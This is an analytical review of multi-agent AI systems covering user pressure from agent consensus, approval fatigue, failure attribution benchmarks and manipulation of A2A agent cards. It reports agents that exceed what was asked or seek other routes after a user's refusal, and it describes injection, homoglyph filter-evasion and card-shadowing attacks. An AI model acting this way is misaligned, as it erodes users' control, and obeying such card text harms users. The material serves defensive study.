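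Confidence rose in every condition, by an average of about 15 points on factual questions and 7 on questions of value. After the second and third rounds, unanimous opposition changed people's confidence more than a lone opponent did (g of 0.80 and 0.67), but only when increases and decreases both count as change. It didn't make people reliably more confident than the other arrangements did. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter workshop paper on the same experiment, states that majority consensus inflates confidence, which is a stronger claim than the full results support. The only reliable difference in direction was that people who watched the agents change sides one by one finished more confident than those who faced a single constant opponent (g of 0.77).

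Some of those who resisted had checked the agents' claims and become more confident in their own view. Others distrusted the agents' agreement, which one participant called "coordinated or scripted". People who enjoy effortful thinking gained less confidence than others. Participants' reports of pressure didn't differ between conditions, so asking users whether they felt pushed would be a poor way to detect pressure.

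The experiment did not test whether people notice wrong answers. The agents opposed each participant's first opinion whether it was right or wrong, and Lee and Lee measured how far opinions moved, not whether they became more accurate. A participant talked out of a false belief about koalas counts the same as one talked out of a true belief. Participants also had nothing at stake and read every argument in the chat, whereas users of a deployed assistant may have money at risk and usually get a summary instead of the arguments.

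### Social pressure from agents

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents made the same scripted points in the same order, however many there were. When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale, whereas participants who heard a single agent moved 0.16 points away from its side.

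Five agents were not reliably more persuasive than one, although people felt more pressure from them. Song and colleagues suggest that this much pressure made some participants resist. The number of agents mattered when the topic was video games but not when it was self-driving cars, so the effect may depend on the topic. It also fits poorly with Lee and Lee's finding that the arrangement of agents hardly mattered on questions of value, though their groups always had three agents.

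Participants felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, but didn't rate what the agents told them as more informative. Song and colleagues attribute this to people thinking of AI agents as copies of one system. If so, the participants correctly judged that the agreement added little evidence, but the group of three still influenced them. One participant felt like an outsider "for a split second" when the host announced that the three agents agreed, which is the same kind of announcement the insurance assistant makes.

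People's resistance to agents may also wear off. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents described an abstract shape to one another in pairs over 40 rounds. People at first avoided wording that they thought came from an AI, then adopted it as it became the group's norm. Once agents made up a third of the group, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards people's. The shape had no correct description, so the experiment shows how habits spread but not whether people's judgement suffered.

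### Approval without scrutiny

Some systems require a person to approve the agents' work before they continue. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of agents that helps researchers write literature reviews, with three mandatory checkpoints. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 participants rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. On a five-point scale, 35% chose 4 or 5 and 30% chose 1 or 2. Participants who expected the system to save more time tended to trust it more (rank correlation 0.30).

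Participants stated these attitudes after a short trial, and those who reported high trust might still have checked the output in a real review. Islam and colleagues also didn't measure how accurate the summaries were, so some of the trust may have been deserved. But a single click satisfies each checkpoint, so the system's records would look the same whether someone read the output carefully or not at all.

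Many coding agents ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, and users' responses are evidence of how people check agents in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. The approval rate alone proves little, since most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. In a more informative test with dangerous commands, human testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a software vendor whose blog relayed Anthropic's figures. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

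Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company used the figures to justify replacing manual approval, so it had an interest in the result, but other evidence is consistent with it. When *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 people for a user study, only 3 reported reading permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

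Approval also fails partly because requests are poorly designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved requests that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The reports can't show how often approvals go wrong, because approvals that cause no problems aren't reported.

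A user who stops approving individual steps may still be supervising. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking every step to watching for problems.

Even when users approve requests carefully, they control only what an agent may access. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to, without exceeding their permissions. After a refusal, agents also tend to look for another way to reach the same goal, which is useful if the user objected to one file but unwelcome if the user objected to the goal itself. Users have even less control on an open platform, because outside reviewers answer to someone else and don't have to ask the user for permission.

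### Agents that check other agents

Companies have responded to approval fatigue by having another model do the checking. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into safe and dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and Hyrax reports that the classifier's performance stayed flat as the session went on. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that passes the final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

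The classifier did far better than the human testers, but it still missed 116 commands. Its catch rate also has to be read together with its false-alarm rate, since a checker that blocked everything would catch every danger. A command that deletes files is easier to recognise as dangerous than bad insurance advice, which can look exactly like good advice.

An agent that checks other agents by reading their arguments can be swayed by them. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, long arguments swayed the deciding agent, and conformity, apparent expertise and rhetorical style could too. Human dissent may not help such an agent. Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed more to a wrong majority when a correct outsider spoke up. This also happened when the majority was labelled as AI and the outsider as human, though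 not when the models reasoned first.

Checking also takes time and money, so agents have to decide when to stop. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, June 2026) used a survival game to measure how they decide. Four agents must assemble a four-part password. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle and can see which agents have endorsed an answer to the other puzzles, but not the answers themselves. An agent can pay one coin to look at another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. A correct password frees every surviving agent with its remaining coins, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random.

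Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was right. Chen measured trust by the drop in paid checks compared with the same model with no memory of earlier games. With a consistently reliable partner, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also made large cuts. Two smaller models changed less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7.

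Checking increased again after failures. When the scripted agent was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game, nearly twice as many as with a reliable partner. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks to the puzzle of the agent that had failed, up from 7%, whereas Opus and Sonnet rechecked the whole team.

Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and the timing of failures mattered more than their number. After failures in the first two games, Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the agent that had failed. When the failures came in the first and fifth games, the share was 24%, about the same as after a single failure. A hostile agent could exploit this by spacing out its errors, although Chen's scripted agent never tried to deceive anyone strategically.

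Chen concludes that "mandated maximal checking is not a safety policy", based mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash's results. In the games with failures, it checked the most, 5.6 times per game, but survived only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Rounds in which nobody submitted a password accounted for 99% of its deaths.

The game's rules contribute a lot to this result. Most deaths for every model came from indecision, because each round of delay causes a death. Chen also compared models that chose to check different amounts and never instructed one model to check more, so Flash may have done badly because it was a weaker model. The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

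The argument is convincing where delay does serious damage, such as during an outage. For the insurance user, though, another day of checking would do little harm, while the wrong policy could leave a flooded house uninsured. Checking was also unusually informative in the game because an agent could solve the puzzle and know the answer, whereas a second insurance reviewer gives another opinion, which may contain the same errors as the first.

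### Interface remedies

Adding a pause has experimental support, though the evidence comes from people using a single AI system. Islam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that forced people to think before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance. People liked these interfaces less, which gives companies a reason not to build them. Lee and Lee propose, but didn't test, a version for groups of agents. If the agents agree quickly or the user's confidence rises, the interface could ask the user for a reason or delay showing that the agents agree. Another untested proposal, from Islam and colleagues, is to save the more demanding checks, such as opening a cited source, for steps where a mistake would do the most harm.

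*Options, Not Clicks* describes a tool that lets users limit an agent's permissions, for example by allowing it to send email only to addresses at one company. In a trial, 16 participants chose limited permissions 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with an ordinary interface. The trial did not test whether the limits would have prevented harm.

Asking people to approve a whole plan may get more attention than asking about each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and approve individual requests with less care. They may also reject more plans because a plan contains more to disagree with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most requests in commercial products show a raw command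 on a single line. Even after people approve a plan, the agents may not follow it.

Lee and Lee suggest labels that tell users when agents draw on the same tools, memory or documents, but this remains untested. They also suggest a rule that an agent may change its view only on new outside evidence, so that agreement can't spread by imitation alone. Either could help when one organisation runs all the agents. On an open platform, the orchestrator would have to rely on what strangers' agents disclose, and a dishonest operator could list three different sources for three copies of the same review. Audit logs could support the labels, but only for systems that keep such logs.

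Lee and Lee's experiment indirectly supports preserving dissent. Participants rated the agents in the minority condition as more trustworthy than those in the unanimous one. Two of the three agents in the minority condition supported the participant, which may have raised the ratings, but the lone opponent scored almost as well as they did. Some participants said the opponent had made them recheck their facts, especially when it gave specific evidence. Vague or repetitive objections seemed stubborn. The experiment didn't test a summary that reports disagreement among the agents, or show whether rechecking led people to the right answer.

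In the insurance case, the assistant could write: "Two reviewers prefer A. The third prefers B because A excludes flood damage." The user could then look for that one clause in policy A, and would lose only a few minutes if the objection turned out to be false.

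## Finding which agent caused a wrong decision

Suppose the user buys policy A on the agents' advice, and after a flood the insurer refuses the claim because A excludes flood damage. The user now wants to know which agent went wrong, perhaps to avoid it next time or to complain to its operator. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means using the transcript of a failed run to identify the responsible agent and the step at which it caused the failure. A step is one recorded action by one agent, such as a message or a tool call.

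### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later papers follow. Let τ be the transcript of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, and imagine a second run, τ′, in which the agent acts correctly at that step. Everything before step t stays the same, and later steps adjust to the correction. The mistake is a decisive error if correcting it turns failure into success:

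Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Several mistakes in one run can meet this condition, because an error often passes through several agents and more than one could have stopped it. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, so that each failure has a single decisive error. *DCFA* (2026) argues that the decisive error is the most useful point for repairing a system. For a user who wants to assign blame, however, choosing the earliest is only a convention, and other conventions would lead to other agents.

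### Three culprits in one log

In this invented log, the reviewers answer in turn and can read earlier replies. Policy A excludes flood damage to the house and its outbuildings, while policy B covers both.

| Step | Agent | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Sends both policies to the reviewers and mentions that the house is near a river |
| 2 | Reviewer 1 | Reports that A excludes flood damage to outbuildings only, and prefers A because it is cheaper |
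| 3 | Reviewer 2 | Repeats that A covers the house against floods, and prefers A |
| 4 | Reviewer 3 | Cites the other two on floods, and prefers A |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Tells the user that three reviewers prefer A |

The orchestrator spoke last and gave the user the bad advice, but it counted the votes correctly. Reviewer 1 made the first error, a misreading. Reviewer 2 cast the deciding vote, which gave A a majority.

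The counterfactual test narrows down which agent caused the wrong decision but doesn't settle it. If Reviewer 1 had read the clause correctly, the other two would probably have repeated the correct reading, and B would have won. Correcting only Reviewer 2 would have made the result depend on which of the first two reviewers Reviewer 3 believed, which can't be determined from the log. Correcting only Reviewer 3 would have left A ahead by two votes to one. The orchestrator could also have prevented the failure by checking the clause before reporting the result. Under the standard definition, Reviewer 1 is responsible because it made the earliest decisive error.

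*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes a failure to the step that made it inevitable. A mistake isn't decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. If the orchestrator had told Reviewer 3 to check the others' claims against the policy, Reviewer 3 would be at fault under this rule.

The standard definition can also fail to identify a culprit. Suppose the reviewers worked separately and all three misread the clause. Correcting any one of them would still leave A with two votes, so no single mistake is decisive. If all three had relied on the same misleading website, correcting the website would have changed the decision, but the website isn't an agent and may not appear in the log.

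*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a real failure by a team of agents looking for the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Honolulu and Braintree. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair went into the final answer.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were trying to answer questions that require web research or other tools. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the question, and the logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

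Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. Each expert marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain. The experts discussed these until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. Labelling took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. The experts didn't rerun the systems, so the labels are their judgments of what a correction would have changed.

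Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways for a language model to identify the agent at fault. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. The table gives results for GPT-4o, averaged over both types of log and over runs with and without the correct answer to the original question.

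| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Naming the agent is easier than finding the step, partly because a log contains fewer agents than steps. Reading the whole log also helps a model compare the agents' behaviour, but GPT-4o struggled to find a particular step in a long text, and the all-at-once method did worse than guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods had a step accuracy close to zero. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was somewhat better than GPT-4o at finding the step, while DeepSeek R1 was slightly worse.

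The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. On the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. Such a count is useful to a company that runs the same system every day, but not to a user who consults three unfamiliar agents once.

### Results in 2026

By October 2026, step accuracy on Who&When had risen to about 50% on the short logs and a third on the long ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports these results with GPT-4o, the same model that had done so badly the year before. The method starts from the wrong final answer and traces back through the steps that supplied information to it. It then works forward through those steps, marking where an error first appears, where an agent passes it on and where an agent corrects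 it. In the insurance log, Reviewer 1 would be the source of the error, Reviewers 2 and 3 would be the agents that passed it on, and the orchestrator's final message would be the symptom.

A second search looks for loops in which agents repeat an action that doesn't work. The two searches produce at most four candidates, and the model judges which correction would have made the run succeed. Without the search that follows the flow of information, step accuracy on the long logs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

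Newer models reach similar accuracy with a simpler approach. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five commercial models directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models identified the right step in 43–52% of short logs and 25–39% of long ones, and the right agent in 57–82% of logs. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, in which case the best model found the right step in four more long logs than the worst.

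Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the internal activity of small open models. When prompted, Qwen2.5 7B found the right step in at most 14.3% of the short logs, whereas a probe of the same model found it in 47.6%. The researchers conclude that models contain information about the error that does not appear in their answers. The probes may also have done better because they learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark, which the prompted models did not see, and picked up patterns such as where errors usually occur.

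The most recent method, from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026), also gives the model less to read. It shows in detail the steps that connect to the final result through handoffs or repeated names and numbers, and shows the rest in outline. With this method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 32.8% of the long logs, compared with 3.4% when it read each log whole.

| Test on Who&When | Model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
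|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, step-by-step | GPT-4o | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Jev | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4% | 32.8% |

Small differences between these rows mean little, because Luo and colleagues gave their model the correct answer to each question, which usually helps, while Liao and Guo and their colleagues did not. Published results also don't always hold in other set-ups. When Luo and colleagues reran an earlier method called CHIEF with two other models, it found the right step in at most 13.8% of the long logs, compared with a published figure of 29.3%.

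The insurance log has only five steps, so the figures for short logs apply. In these 2026 tests, even the best methods named the wrong agent in more than a quarter of short logs. That accuracy may be enough to help a developer decide where to look first, but it is a weak basis for accusing a firm.

### Disagreement about the culprit

Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. Of the marked steps, 56.1% were marked by only one expert and 16.2% by all three. Some disagreements were about strategy. If one expert expects the agents to search the web first and another thinks starting with code is fine, they will blame different steps.

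In and colleagues argue that models have scored badly mainly because benchmarks accept a single answer. Their data show that this answer is often debatable, but not that the models are good at the original task. Marking every faulty step leaves more room for disagreement than choosing one decisive step. Their scoring also rewards a model for ranking steps much as the experts did, so the results can't be compared directly with step accuracy.

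*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failures from longer runs, which average 156 steps. When two people labelled the same log, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time and the same responsible role 66.1% of the time. The best automated method in the paper, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell short of this, matching the final labels on 24.1% of steps and 51.1% of roles. Always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have got about 40% of roles right.

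These errors were hard to trace partly because a median of 48 steps followed them. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of two nights. Later agents checked the budget and corrected a different mistake, but the wrong room price remained.

### Incomplete logs on open platforms

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, released in April 2026, contains 220 failures recorded with every agent's inputs, instructions and tools. With these full traces, GPT-4o named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With only the outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

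Finding which agent made the first error can require each agent's inputs as well as its replies. In the insurance log, suppose the orchestrator had shortened policy A before sending it and cut the words "the house and" from the exclusion. Reviewer 1 would then have read the text it was given correctly, and the first error would be the orchestrator's. The recorded replies would be the same whether the orchestrator or Reviewer 1 made the first error.

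On an open platform, the orchestrator can record what it sent to each reviewer and what came back, so the user could check whether a reviewer received a shortened policy. But A2A hides the rest of a remote agent's work, so the user can't see whether Reviewer 1 misread the document, copied a website or passed the job to a fourth agent. Each operator has only its own log, if it keeps one. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes the same gap in the screens people use to supervise agents, where each view shows one agent's tool calls and none shows the whole chain.

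Even if every operator handed over its log, someone would still have to put the steps in order, because the standard definition depends on which error came first. Different organisations' clocks may disagree. Messages establish the order of the steps they connect, because a message must be sent before it can be received, but they may not connect the steps of two reviewers working in parallel.

The logs also may not show who runs each agent. "Reviewer 1" could be just a network address that its operator can abandon after a complaint. If one company secretly runs all three reviewers, correctly tracing the decision to Reviewer 1 still doesn't identify that company.

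The methods also rely on the recorded steps being accurate, but a dishonest operator could edit its log before sharing it. The failures in these benchmarks are ordinary mistakes or errors that researchers inserted. Cryptographic evidence can show that a particular computation ran, but not that the agent read the policy correctly. Finding the decisive error also doesn't establish who is legally responsible for it.

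### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph would make the steps easier to connect. Its points are agents and events, such as messages, tool results and changes to memory. Its lines show which event supplied information, instructions or authority to another. In the insurance log, a line from step 2 to step 3 would show that Reviewer 2 took its reading from Reviewer 1. If Reviewer 2 had consulted the policy itself, there would be a line from the policy to step 3.

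Explicit dependency or provenance graphs are rare in security research. In their September 2026 review, Yang and colleagues found 20 security evaluations that recorded full execution traces, but only one, Agent-BOM, reported such a graph. The traces from the other 19 may show that one agent received a malicious message and another later used a tool, without showing whether the message led to the tool use.

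Even a complete graph doesn't prove what caused a failure, because Reviewer 2 may have received Reviewer 1's message and ignored it. Yang and colleagues recommend testing the suspected path by replaying the run or removing part of it. The user's orchestrator could try this by asking Reviewer 2 the same question again without Reviewer 1's reply. If Reviewer 2 now chooses B, that suggests it had copied Reviewer 1. But one repeat is weak evidence, because a model's answers vary and the operator may have changed the software since.

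Investigators also need to know how each agent used what it received. Guo and colleagues first gave their model the full log and a graph showing which steps depended on which. Adding the graph changed step accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points across four sets of logs. They then had the model judge whether the receiving agent in selected handoffs had misread its source, repeated an existing error or corrected one. Adding these judgments raised step accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set.

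### The privacy cost of tracing

The parts of a log that help most with attribution are also sensitive. In Chen and colleagues' tests, removing the agents' inputs reduced step accuracy from 30% to 19%, and removing the system description, including prompts and tools, reduced it to 23%. For an insurance review, the inputs include the user's address, finances and perhaps medical history, and the system description contains what the operator wants to hide from competitors. The user and the operators therefore each have a reason to withhold data that an investigator needs.

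Collecting all the logs in one place would help an investigator but would also give whoever holds them a detailed record of every user. Yang and colleagues warn that broader oversight concentrates sensitive data and control in this way. Operators could instead share a graph of which agents contacted each other, without the contents of their messages. That would reveal less, but an investigator couldn't use it to tell whether an agent had misread a message or copied it faithfully. The graph alone could also expose private facts, for example by showing that a user's agent had contacted a cancer specialist's agent.

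For some claims, the user can avoid most of this burden by asking for evidence in advance. The orchestrator could require each reviewer to quote the clause behind every statement about a policy, then check the quotation against its own copy of the policy. In the insurance log, this would probably have exposed the error at step 2, before the other reviewers repeated it, and nobody would have had to share a private log. Quotations wouldn't help with claims that rest on sources the user can't see, such as a reviewer's own records of how often each insurer pays.

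## How agents find and select unknown agents

The insurance user's orchestrator found the three reviewers in a public registry and had never dealt with them before. It chose them by reading their agent cards, which the reviewers' operators had written. An operator can therefore influence the decision before its agent reads either policy.

### From a published card to a chosen agent

Discovery under A2A takes four steps.

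1. A provider publishes an agent card. Version 1.0 of the standard defines 14 fields, eight of them compulsory. Most hold technical details, but the name, description, provider and list of skills contain ordinary prose. (On a card, a "skill" is an advertised ability, not a package that an agent loads.) Each skill can come with sample requests, which Ghumare compares to product copy.

2. The orchestrator gets the card's address. Besides providers' websites and registries, the A2A Project lists settings that a developer entered in advance.

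3. The orchestrator fetches the card and copies its prose into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, place the trust boundary at this step, because a stranger's words now sit beside the user's instructions. No person reviews them first.

4. The model chooses an agent, and the orchestrator sends it the task. A2A gives skills no formal meaning that a program could match to a task, so Ghumare notes that the matching usually falls to a model or to rules the developer writes.

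In a large registry, untrusted text can affect the choice before the model reads anything. A model can't easily read thousands of cards, so a search program may rank them first. *SSR* (2026) describes a program that ranks cards by the abilities they list and passes only a fixed number to the model. A provider who packs a card with likely search terms could push honest competitors off this shortlist.

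### Three groups of card manipulation

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten attacks, which they group by purpose.

Some attacks steer which agent is selected. One live card, for an agent called Einstein, included the claim that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for anyone seeking crypto agents. This reads much like advertising and contains no direct order. A set of fixed rules rated the card only suspicious, while language models acting as judges rated it malicious. Other attacks in this group use explicit instructions to the model, unsupported accuracy figures or requests for a favourable verdict from a security checker.

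A second group misrepresents what the agent can do. For example, a weather assistant's card might also list cryptocurrency transactions. A provider can also list skills that seem harmless separately but are risky together, such as reading a user's files and sending email.

The remaining attacks help a card avoid detection. An attacker might replace the Latin letter "a" with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter, so that a filter misses a particular word but the model can still interpret the sentence. Attackers can also bury an instruction in a long harmless description, disguise the address that receives the work, or leave out details that a checker needs.

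An attacker needs only a cheap domain name to publish such a card. Breaking into an established provider's website and replacing its card takes more effort, but the attacker then gains any trust the provider has earned.

### How many cards are public

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for cards on 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 web index. They found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people independently labelled each card and agreed on 300. After discussing the rest, they judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. They judged only the text, so a card judged benign could still belong to an agent that steals data.

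The small number of cards suggests that hardly anyone yet publishes agents for strangers to find through A2A's fixed address. More than 150 organisations support the standard, but a company can use it internally or with partners whose addresses it already has. An assistant looking for three insurance reviewers among 310 cards on every subject might well find none.

The count probably misses some public agents. The standard changed the card's file name in July 2025, and version 1.0 replaced the field that gives an agent's address. The researchers counted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, so they may have rejected older cards. A probe of registered domains may also miss agents on subdomains and those listed only in registries. Even if the true number were ten times higher, public cards would still be rare.

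Finding only one malicious card is weak evidence that open discovery is safe, because orchestrators seldom look for unknown agents' cards and attackers therefore gain little by deceiving them. Attackers would gain more if assistants with millions of users began looking for these cards.

### Detecting manipulated cards

An orchestrator could have a second model inspect each card first. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checking system in which this judge has no tools or memory, so a deceptive card can only make it return a wrong verdict. They tested nine models as the judge.

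| Judge | Caught, 260 synthetic attacks | Caught, 600 altered real cards | Caught, 28 problematic live cards | False alarms, 282 benign live cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 97.0% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5% | 91.0% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.8% | 68.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Phi-4 | 42.7% | 56.8% | 100% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 25.8% | 33.7% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

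Detection of the synthetic attacks ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small open model, to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. The scoring makes weak judges look somewhat worse than they would be in use, because it counted a verdict of "suspicious" as a miss when a card was meant to be malicious. A cautious orchestrator would reject suspicious cards too.

A high detection rate is of little use if the judge also rejects honest agents. Phi-4 caught all 28 problematic live cards but also flagged nearly half of the benign ones. Even GPT-5.5 flagged 14 benign cards along with 25 problematic ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong.

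Most judges found subtle promotion harder to recognise than explicit instructions. On the synthetic cards, GPT-5.5 caught 86% of attempts to manipulate rankings, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57%, and Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo each caught 17%. The experiments didn't measure how often the manipulative text would have changed an orchestrator's choice.

### What a signature covers

A provider can sign its card with a private key. Its software first puts the card into a standard form so that spacing and field order don't affect the signature. The orchestrator fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the content since it was signed.

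Signing an agent's card can stop shadowing, an attack in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address that receives the work. But the orchestrator has to check that the key belongs to the real provider, because the attacker can sign the altered copy with a different key. A2A makes signatures optional, and they don't protect an orchestrator that accepts unsigned cards.

Ghumare writes that signing an agent's card protects the card's integrity but does not establish identity. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the card, so it identifies the publisher only if the orchestrator knows who holds that key.

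The text of a signed agent card may still be false. Suppose insurer A signs a card for an "independent insurance reviewer". The signature is valid because insurer A published the card, but the reviewer isn't independent. The signature could help the user if it revealed insurer A as the publisher. It couldn't show that the reviewer is accurate or has current premiums, because both depend on what the agent does after it receives a task.

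### Speed, position and wording

Even when every card is accurate, agents choose between offers for reasons that have little to do with quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistants bought meals or building work for customers and other agents represented the businesses. Each assistant searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. It was supposed to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements.

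The assistants accepted the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first every time in some conditions. The paper puts the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. An insurance reviewer could exploit this by replying quickly instead of reading the policies carefully.

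Giving assistants more search results made their choices worse. Bansal and colleagues measured customers' total benefit, the value of the orders that met their needs minus all the money spent. When the number of results in the restaurant market rose from 3 to 100, total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. When the researchers gave assistants the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so poor search accounts for much of the loss.

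The businesses could also put false awards, invented reviews or prompt injections in their descriptions. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injections often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and reviews also influenced the smaller models.

The order of search results had little effect on the leading models in the Microsoft test, but product position affected agents' choices in another study. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents eight products in two rows of four and shuffled their positions. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference, and strong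 position effects remained when they received a plain data list instead of a web page. The agents in the Microsoft test chose among only three businesses and could question them before buying, which may explain the difference.

Sellers can exploit these preferences without lying. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions using data on competitors' sales. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. A provider could tune an agent card in the same way, but the gain may disappear when the buying model changes. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

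Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured such preferences among tools that could all do the same job. They gave seven models ten sets of five tools and rotated the order in which each set appeared. If a set contains K tools and tool i receives a share Pᵢ of the choices, the bias is

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

The bias is the share of choices that would have to move to other tools for all tools to be chosen equally often. If one of five tools receives 60% of the choices and the others 10% each, the bias is 0.4. The researchers calculated it once for the tools and once for their positions in the list, then averaged the two. The averages ranged from 0.25 for Qwen3 235B to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

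The best predictor of which tool a model chose was how closely the tool's description matched the wording of the request. Choosing this way is sensible when descriptions are accurate, but it also rewards providers who guess what users will ask and word their descriptions to match.

### Trust in familiar labels

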